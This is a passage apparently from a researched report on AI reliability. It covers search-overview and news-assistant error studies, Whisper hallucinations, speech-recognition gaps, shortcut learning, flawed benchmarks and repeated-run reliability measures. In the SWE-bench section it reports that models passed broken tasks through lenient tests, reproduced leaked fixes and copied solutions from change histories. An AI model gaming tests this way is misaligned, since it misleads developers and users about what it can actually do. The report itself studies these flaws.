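This calculation assumes that every search shows an overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question. Neither is likely. Markowska (2026), *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, an article from a Polish readership research organisation, cites expert estimates that AI answers appear for about 20% of Google searches on average and nearly 50% on some subjects. The table shows how the result changes with the share of searches that show an overview and with the error rate. The 3% error rate is an invented figure for easier, everyday questions.

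| Searches with an overview | Wrong answers an hour at 9% | Wrong answers an hour at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 million | 17 million |
| 50% | 26 million | 9 million |
| 20% | 10 million | 3 million |

"Millions an hour" is a reasonable estimate, but "tens of millions" requires assumptions near the top of the table. All these figures count answers shown, not people misled, since some users don't read the overview and others notice the mistake. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The overview said there were no credible reports of his death, but a newspaper headline about it appeared directly below.

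### How journalists rated news answers

For the EBU and BBC study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 shared questions about the news. They asked them in 14 languages between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches, and some broadcasters added their own. In total, 271 journalists rated 3,062 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. The main results cover the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

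The journalists rated accuracy, sourcing, the separation of fact from opinion, commentary the assistant added, and context. An accuracy problem was "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Some answers had several issues.

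| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Facts | Direct quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% |

The last column covers only answers that contained quotations. Gemini had by far the worst overall score because of its sourcing, but it had the smallest share of significant factual errors. Its lead over Perplexity on that measure could be chance. Someone choosing an assistant by the overall score would reject the one that did best on facts.

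Results also varied by subject. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The death toll had risen over several days, so the assistants could find many articles that disagreed, whereas the number of host countries had not changed.

The EBU's 45% and Oumi's 9% measure different things. Oumi's 9% is the share of overviews that got one short factual question wrong. The EBU's 45% covers answers that failed on any of five criteria, so a correct answer without links would count. The closest equivalent to Oumi's 9% is the EBU's 20% for accuracy problems, but that covers every fact and quotation in a longer answer about the news. If an overview has to be both correct and fully supported, Oumi's failure rate rises to 61%, but Oumi counted every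 unsupported detail, while the EBU's 45% leaves out minor problems. The two studies also tested different products. The EBU left out AI Overviews because they often did not appear for its news questions.

Some features of the EBU study may have raised its figures. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Users rarely ask for this, and it may have made sourcing harder. The journalists worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their reporting, but project teams rechecked the evidence for every significant issue. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, still found significant issues in 53% of answers and the BBC in 37%, although both tested in English. The DW journalists may have been stricter, or the assistants may have handled BBC pages better.

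The BBC's 37% was an improvement on the 51% it had found about six months earlier. The first round had 362 answers and the second had 237, so this drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in significant accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be. The two rounds were also not fully comparable. The second was less likely to include fast-developing stories, which are difficult for assistants, but it used free versions of three assistants that the BBC had first tested in paid versions.

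### Later tests of news and election answers

According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Markowska reports that a Polish replication presented in January 2026 had similar results.

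Two tests before the US midterm elections of November 2026 had very different results. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, found at least one factual error in nearly 40% of answers from eight models. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a non-profit, tested seven chatbots and search features and found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) notes that the news agency report on Forum AI's study did not say how many questions Forum AI asked or how it scored the answers. Forum AI had also found errors in about 36% of election answers in May, so its questions or scoring may be harsher than IFPG's.

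IFPG's 5.1% rate rises to 10.9% if misleading claims are included, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Of the answers to questions about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could cause someone to miss a deadline or skip a required step. Claude's answers to about one in three voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because IFPG had partly used developer access instead of the public website. IFPG said it had compared the two and found similar results.

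Forum AI found that Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November as the deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania. The real deadline was a week earlier, so a voter who relied on the answer could not have voted by post.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that they were usually right and resisted well-known false claims. But on 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. When asked how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of the year, Gemini subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The arithmetic was correct, but the result, 12,210, included the arrivals on 1 August. A reader who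 followed a link to the official figures would not find 12,210 there and might not see where it came from.

Chatbots have also done well against foreign propaganda. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested popular chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse, so the chatbots' results do not extend to every product that uses the same kind of model.

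### Speech recognisers that write during silence

When someone asks a search assistant a question aloud, a speech recogniser first turns it into text. If the recogniser gets a name wrong, the assistant may accurately summarise pages about the wrong person.

OpenAI's Whisper processes audio in segments of up to 30 seconds. One network converts the sound into lists of numbers, and a second writes the transcript from them, the way a translation system writes a translation. If nobody speaks, the transcript should be empty, but the second network may still write a sentence. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) traces this to Whisper's training data, 680,000 hours of internet audio that nobody checked by hand. Some stretches of silence, noise or music came with unrelated text, so the model learned to produce text for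 them.

Whisper has a filter to catch text transcribed from segments with no speech. It uses the estimated probability that a segment contains no speech and the model's confidence in its transcript. High confidence can override a high no-speech probability, so a stock phrase that the model has seen thousands of times may get through. Making the filter stricter risks deleting quiet speech.

*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) reports that Whisper produced text for 40.3% of 301,317 clips without speech. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of these hallucinations, and others were subtitle credits, which suggests that Whisper had learned these phrases from video captions. The length of the clip mattered more than the type of sound. In a smaller test, Whisper invented text for 52% of one-second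 clips, 12% of ten-second clips and 62% of thirty-second clips.

Non-speech sound can also cause errors in transcripts of real speech. Barański and colleagues took 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before or after the speech. They detected hallucinations in 0.3% of transcripts with one second of added sound and 44.5% with 30 seconds, and most of the latter repeated the same words over and over.

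One effective remedy is to remove silence and noise before Whisper processes the recording. In another test with added sounds, the word error rate was 104.8% without treatment. SileroVAD, a program that detects speech and cuts out the rest, reduced it to 8.0%, while an older detector reduced it only to 68.3%. Deleting repeated text and known stock phrases after using SileroVAD lowered the rate to 6.5%. These recordings were deliberately difficult, with far more silence and noise than most dictation. Barański and colleagues also fixed a setting that Whisper normally changes to retry a doubtful segment, so its usual error rate may be lower.

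Hallucinations are much less common in recordings of people talking. Koenecke and colleagues found in 2024 that about 1% of Whisper transcripts contained unsupported content, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). About 38% of these, or roughly one transcript in 260, included potentially harmful or misleading statements. Hallucinations were more common in recordings with long pauses. The study included people with aphasia, a language disorder that often causes such pauses, so people who already struggle to make themselves understood were the most likely to have invented text in their transcripts.

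### Gaps between groups of speakers

Speech recognisers can also be less accurate for some groups even when they invent nothing. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, or about seven and about four errors per 20 words.

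The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary or grammar could not explain it. Koenecke and colleagues attributed it to the part of the systems that interprets sounds, which was probably trained on too few recordings of Black speakers. Recording conditions may have contributed, because the interviews with Black speakers came from the eastern US and those with white speakers from California.

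The companies have changed their systems since 2020, so these error rates describe older versions. Researchers are still studying the problem, for instance in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025), which uses recordings from the Pacific Northwest. The 2026 street-name test by Zhou and colleagues compared speakers by language, not race, so it does not show whether the gap found in 2020 has narrowed.

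## Why errors cluster and why test sets miss them

In 2020, speech recognisers did worse for Black speakers, probably because the training data contained too few recordings of them. A shortage of examples is one of several reasons why errors cluster on particular kinds of input. Many test sets miss these weaknesses because they have the same gaps as the training data, and some contain errors of their own.

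### Training for the average

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of how far its outputs are from the right answers. They normally minimise the average loss over all training examples, so each group counts in proportion to its size, as it does in overall accuracy. The worst-group loss is the highest average loss of any group.

Suppose 98% of inputs are of a common kind and 2% are of a rare kind. If each wrong answer has a loss of 1 and each right answer a loss of 0, the average loss is the error rate.

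| | Loss on common inputs | Loss on rare inputs | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.032 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.98 × 0.04 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.041 | 0.10 |

Ordinary training would select model A, although it gets 60% of the rare inputs wrong and model B only 10%. There are 49 times as many common inputs as rare ones here, so a gain of one percentage point on the common inputs offsets a loss of up to 49 points on the rare ones.

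In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) compared ordinary training with a method that minimises the worst-group loss. They tested both on three tasks: telling waterbirds from landbirds, recognising blond hair in photos of celebrities, and deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. The table shows test accuracy for networks whose training they stopped early.

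| Task | Average, ordinary training | Worst group, ordinary training | Average, worst-group training | Worst group, worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.8% | 66.0% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Someone who saw only the averages would choose ordinary training on all three tasks.

The weight of each group is only part of the explanation. When Sagawa and colleagues kept training until the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, ordinary training did better on the worst group of birds (60.0%). On hair colour, however, both methods got just 41.1% of the worst group right. A network that classifies every training photo correctly has almost no loss left to reduce, however the groups are weighted. The networks had fitted the few rare photos without learning much that applied to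 new ones.

Worst-group training also needs a group label on every training example, so it can't protect a group that nobody has identified.

### Shortcuts

Sagawa and colleagues made the bird photos by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photos showed a waterbird on land. A network can therefore classify most of the photos correctly from the background alone, but a network that does this will classify a duck in a meadow as a landbird.

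The background is a shortcut, a feature that appears with the right answer in most examples but does not determine it. In the sentence task, the shortcut is a word such as "never", which appears in many of the contradictory pairs. Machine translation relies on a similar shortcut when it translates every doctor as "he", and so does OCR when it turns "Smyth" into "Smith".

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the skin around lesions they considered cancerous, so the ink predicted cancer well in the hospital's archive. It can't help diagnose patients who have not yet seen a doctor, because they have no ink marks.

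An ordinary test set does not reveal a shortcut because developers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing, and that part contains the same ink marks.

### Distribution shift

Training shapes a network's behaviour only on inputs like those in the training data. When a deployed network receives different inputs, its accuracy can fall even if people find those inputs no harder.

It is often hard to tell whether new inputs are unfamiliar or just harder to read. PureDocBench, the document benchmark with three versions of every page, at least keeps the content the same. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* reports that scores were an average of 11.6 points out of 100 lower on recaptured pages, which include photographs of printouts and screens, than on clean ones, but only 3.3 points lower on pages with simulated damage. A developer who tested a system only with simulated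 damage would have expected less than a third of the real loss.

Multi-stage systems built for documents lost 14.2 points on the recaptured pages, and general vision-language models lost 9.3. Training on a wider variety of images may have helped the general models, but the two types also differ in size and design.

The makeup of a rare group can also change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of species in the smallest group of bird photos. Most methods for protecting the worst-performing group then became less accurate on it. One method had done slightly better than the paper's own on the original photos, but its worst-group accuracy fell by about 35% after the change.

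### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Two networks can have the same test score and still behave differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. It happens because many different solutions fit the training data and do equally well on the test, and which one the developer gets depends on chance.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the training examples. They then tested all the copies on ordinary ImageNet photos, altered versions of those photos, and ObjectNet, a set of photos showing familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

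| Test photos | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be about half a point apart on the unaltered photos and about 11 points apart on the pixelated ones. Distribution shift causes the falling averages, but by itself it would lower every copy's score equally. The differences between copies come from underspecification. Choosing the copy with the best ImageNet score would help little, because that score was only weakly related to the scores on altered photos.

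D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a medical system. They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photos of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies differed more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two of them had nearly identical calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy) on the four familiar cameras but not on the new one. A clinic with that camera could get a better or worse system depending on the random seed used in training, and the standard test would not show which it had.

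### Groups without labels

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses "hidden stratification" to mean that a single label covers several different groups. The label "lung cancer", for instance, includes solid and partly solid tumours, which look different on a scan.

One network found 98.1% of hip fractures on X-rays. When a radiologist divided the fractures by location and appearance, the network had found only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which are the ones a doctor is most likely to need help with. Subtle fractures made up only 6% of the total, so the lower detection rate barely affected the overall figure.

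The collapsed-lung detectors that relied on chest drains are a more serious example. Their performance was measured by AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network's overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain, so the overall figure mostly measured performance on patients whom doctors had already treated.

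### Searching for weak slices

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for such groups. An expert can list the important groups in advance and label the test data accordingly, as the radiologist did with the fractures. This is slow and misses any group the expert doesn't think of. Reviewers can also look for patterns in the errors, which is how a radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the model missed had no drain, but they may overlook rare patterns.

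The third way is to let software propose the groups. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers before it gives an answer, and images it treats as similar have similar lists. A clustering program groups the lists, and the developer compares error rates between clusters and looks at the worst ones. In the collapsed-lung data, 17% of images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so someone looking at both would have had a good chance of spotting the difference. The method failed on a set of bone X-rays, where the clusters contained similar shares of the known groups.

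This kind of search depends on the network's own features. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore differences irrelevant to the task, such as small variations in how a machine took the image. If such a variation causes errors but leaves little trace in the features, clustering may miss it. Recorded details such as age or hospital don't always help either, because clinically important failures do not always match the information developers have (*Beyond Metadata*, 2026).

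Searches for weak slices also produce false alarms. Suppose a system is 95% accurate on every kind of input, and a developer checks 200 slices of 20 items each. By chance, about three slices will contain at least four errors and appear to be at most 80% accurate. The developer needs fresh examples of the same kind to tell a real weakness from bad luck.

### Mistakes that models share

A second model would be a good check on the first if the two made unrelated mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong.

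| Collection of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, by chance | Same wrong answer, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of four-option questions, and both are wrong on 5%. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, they share a wrong answer on 3% of all questions. Comparing their answers would expose 70% of the first model's errors but appear to confirm the other 30%. If their errors were independent, the comparison would appear to confirm only about 3% of the first model's errors.

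Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

Developers train their models on much of the same web text, so the models can pick up the same false statements and shortcuts. But some of the measured agreement between models' errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong on a question, two models that both answer correctly are counted as sharing an error, and this would happen most often with the most accurate models.

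Shared mistakes also affect the results when language models grade other models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key and found that this overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the key counted shared mistakes as correct. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, whose correct answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong.

### Test items easier than real inputs

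The WMT25 organisers deliberately chose difficult texts, but many benchmarks use whatever data is easy to obtain. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 12.3% took their items only from readily available datasets. The paper illustrates the risk with a no-calculator maths exam. Exam writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score is weak evidence of the ability to solve problems with large numbers.

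*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) shows how much a score can depend on the particular items in a test. Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing models fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, apparently because the new photos were slightly harder. Models that did better on the old photos generally also did better on the new ones, so the original test had ranked them fairly well but overstated their accuracy.

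### Wrong reference answers

Wrong reference answers, like those in OmniDocBench and SimpleQA, can lower the scores of accurate systems. They can also hide real failures, because developers who know a benchmark contains mistakes may blame those mistakes for every remaining error.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined 15 older benchmarks that developers considered nearly solved. They gave the questions to several language models and inspected by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. They corrected errors in the key and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory, including one that gave the number of cattle stalls as ten at the start and twenty at the end.

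Faulty items had caused more than half of the models' apparent errors in eight of the 14 benchmarks for which this share was calculated. Without these items, the average number of errors per model in SVAMP, a set of simple maths problems, fell from 18.8 to 4.3. Some faulty items probably remain, because nobody inspected questions where every model agreed with a wrong reference answer. Shared mistakes make such agreement more likely.

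The errors that remained after the cleaning were real, and some were systematic. When asked which of two events in a text happened second, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Small named the first event more than 85% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had trouble with division. In one problem, it correctly worked out that a school trip needed 737 buses, then "rounded up" to 738. It made this mistake 20% of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number. A score of 95% on the original benchmarks did not reveal these patterns. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their successors may not have the same faults.

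Wrong reference answers can distort other measures more than they distort accuracy. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes this effect in a test of customer service agents. An agent that was confident and right looked overconfident whenever the answer key was wrong. Removing the tasks with known grading errors raised almost every agent's score for predicting its own success.

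### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of AI models' programming ability. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug report in an open-source project. A model is given the report and the code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and serious flaws were found in 59.4% of the 138.

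Many of the hidden tests required details that no programmer could have known. In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which were unusually likely to have flaws. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure progress.

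Leaked answers, by contrast, raise scores. The bug reports and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning mentioned a later version of the software that introduced a parameter the hidden tests required but the task did not specify. When OpenAI probed models from three companies, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem and its fix from the problem's ID alone, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reproduced a complete fix.

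OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder test. It withdrew that recommendation after auditing SWE-bench Pro too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check flagged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks, and a separate review by engineers flagged 34.1%.

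Models passed some of the broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The engineers named tests that accept an incomplete fix as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, which is too few to explain all 10.3 points above 70%. Models may also have guessed some hidden requirements or seen the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

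Strict tests lower the scores of models that solve the stated problem in their own way, while leaks and lenient tests raise the scores of models that haven't solved it. Two models may therefore have the same score for different reasons, so these errors don't usefully cancel out.

### What a score measures

A benchmark can have correct answers and no leaks and still not measure the ability it is named for. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for it. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models.

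Benchmark tasks often also require a skill they aren't meant to test. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a fixed format such as JSON, a notation for structured data. A model that gets the answer right but leaves out a bracket may then score the same as one that gets it wrong.

The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it offers little evidence about newer benchmarks. It also rests on expert judgements that often differed. On 46 papers that two experts reviewed, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The low share of statistical tests is probably more reliable than the share of contested definitions.

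The test set-up can matter as much as the questions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports two scores for OpenAI's flagship model on a benchmark of interactive puzzles, both from the same day in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles, and 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

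The foundation compares Astra with other models using the 62.7%, since they all run on the standard harness. The 99.9% may be a better guide for someone who will use Astra with OpenAI's features. Either figure is misleading if the harness isn't named, and anyone who compared Astra's 99.9% with another company's standard score would mistake a gain from the surrounding software for a gain from the model.

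### Larger models and weak slices

Larger models make fewer errors on most weak slices, and some developers expect these slices to disappear as models grow. On the cleaned benchmarks of Vendrow and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3.1 had an average error rate of 4.0% with 70 billion parameters and 1.9% with 405 billion. In tests by D'Amour and colleagues, a larger image classifier trained on far more photos got 55.5% of the pixelated images right, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. Its copies differed less from one another than ResNet-50's did on the pixelated images, but more on the photos with altered contrast.

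PureDocBench allows a more recent comparison, because it includes one family of models, Qwen3.5, in several sizes.

| Parameters | Clean pages | Recaptured pages | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 60.8 | 47.9 | 12.8 |
| 2 billion | 66.2 | 55.9 | 10.3 |
| 4 billion | 73.5 | 63.5 | 10.0 |
| 9 billion | 73.9 | 65.5 | 8.4 |
| 27 billion | 72.1 | 65.9 | 6.2 |
| 122 billion | 76.1 | 69.9 | 6.3 |
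| 397 billion | 69.1 | 62.7 | 6.4 |

The loss halves between the smallest model and the one with 27 billion parameters, then stays at about 6 points. The largest model scored lower on recaptured pages than the one with 4 billion parameters. The two largest models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their sizes are not fully comparable with those of the others.

Model size may still help, particularly with unfamiliar images. Kimi K2.6, a general model with about a trillion parameters, had almost the same average score over the three versions of each page as MinerU2.5-Pro, a document specialist with 1.2 billion. But Kimi lost 4.3 points on recaptured pages, while MinerU lost 13.3.

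A model with a better average can still have a severe weakness. OpenAI's o3-mini got 6 of the 1,236 cleaned maths questions wrong, but 35 of the 164 questions on one reading test. The Princeton researchers found that the accuracy of leading models rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while a combined measure of their consistency, robustness and ability to predict failure improved only slightly. No comparable result covers the strongest models of late 2026. If different models' errors also become more alike as the models improve, as Kim and colleagues found, switching to another company's model will help less with the weaknesses that remain.

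Some weaknesses depend more on what developers train a model to do than on its size. On Amazon's misspelled pages, the large Qwen model did little better than the small one at copying words with similar-looking letters swapped in. GLM-OCR, a model built for reading documents, did much better than both.

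## Measuring reliability over repeated runs, long tasks and rare failures

Most benchmark scores come from one attempt at each task, so they don't show whether a system that succeeded once would succeed again. In 2024, New York City's official chatbot gave ten journalists different, incorrect answers to the same question, according to Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Asking the question once would have revealed a wrong answer but not the inconsistency. A few runs per task are enough to reveal inconsistency, but showing that a serious failure is rare can take thousands of runs.

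### Success in any run or in every run

Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ

A benchmark reports the average of these values over its tasks. Suppose two agents both succeed in 90% of attempts. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on each task, while the steady agent always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails the rest.

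| Attempts (*k*) | Erratic, pass@*k* | Erratic, pass^*k* | Steady, pass@*k* | Steady, pass^*k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 81% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 66% | 90% | 90% |
| 8 | over 99.99% | 43% | 90% | 90% |

The steady agent is usually easier to deploy, because if staff can tell in advance which tasks it always fails, they can take those over. They would have to check every result from the erratic agent.

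The erratic agent is better if results are easy to check. A programmer with a good set of software tests can run the agent twice and keep whichever version passes, which raises the success rate to 99%. Rerunning the steady agent on tasks it failed doesn't help. Pass@*k* therefore suits work that people can check and retry, and pass^*k* suits actions that are hard to undo, such as sending money.

Evaluators have to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the observed success rate would give 64%, but that method slightly overestimates pass^2 on average. Five runs are too few to estimate pass^8 by counting, because that requires groups of eight runs.

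### Twelve measures of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues turned their four components of reliability into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The table includes the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one of their two benchmarks, taken from Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Component | Measure | What it captures | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
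| Consistency | Outcome | Same success or failure in every run | 0.83 |
| | Action types | Same kinds of action in every run | 0.88 |
| | Action order | Same sequence of actions | 0.82 |
| | Resources | Similar cost and time | 0.84 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 1.00 |
| | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats change | 0.92 |
| | Wording | Accuracy kept when instructions are rephrased | 1.00 |
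| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.89 |
| | Discrimination | Successes get higher confidence than failures | 0.72 |
| | Brier score | Confidence is close to the actual outcome | 0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.94 |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations | 0.40 |

The preprint covered 14 models, and the version published at ICML, a machine learning conference, covers 15, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The second, τ-bench, simulates customer service at an airline. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24.

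They ran each task five times. They also tested each agent with rephrased instructions, altered data formats and tools that had a 20% chance of failing. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the agent's actions for broken rules.

### The outcome consistency formula

If *p̂* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds on a task, the task's outcome consistency is

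(2*p̂* − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Five runs with yes-or-no outcomes allow only three values.

| Successes in five runs | Final version | Preprint |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 | 0 |

The preprint's zeros came from an error in estimating variance. Each task's score was 1 minus the ratio of the variance between runs to the largest variance possible at that success rate. For five yes-or-no outcomes, the variance estimate was 5/4 of the correct value, so every task with mixed results got 1 − 5/4 = −0.25, which the software then raised to 0. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* credits four outside readers with pointing out the error.

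The preprint's score was therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. Rabanser and colleagues reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75% in their post about the preprint, but these figures are not comparable with scores from the final version.

The corrected formula still somewhat overstates agents' consistency when there are few runs. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but five runs often split four to one or more unevenly by chance, so the average score is 0.2. The erratic agent above would average 0.71 instead of its true 0.64, while the steady agent would score 1.

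Outcome consistency also scores repeated failure as highly as repeated success, so it is useful only alongside accuracy. The least accurate of the 15 agents succeeded in only 16.7% of runs but had an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than that of ten other agents.

### What the agent tests found

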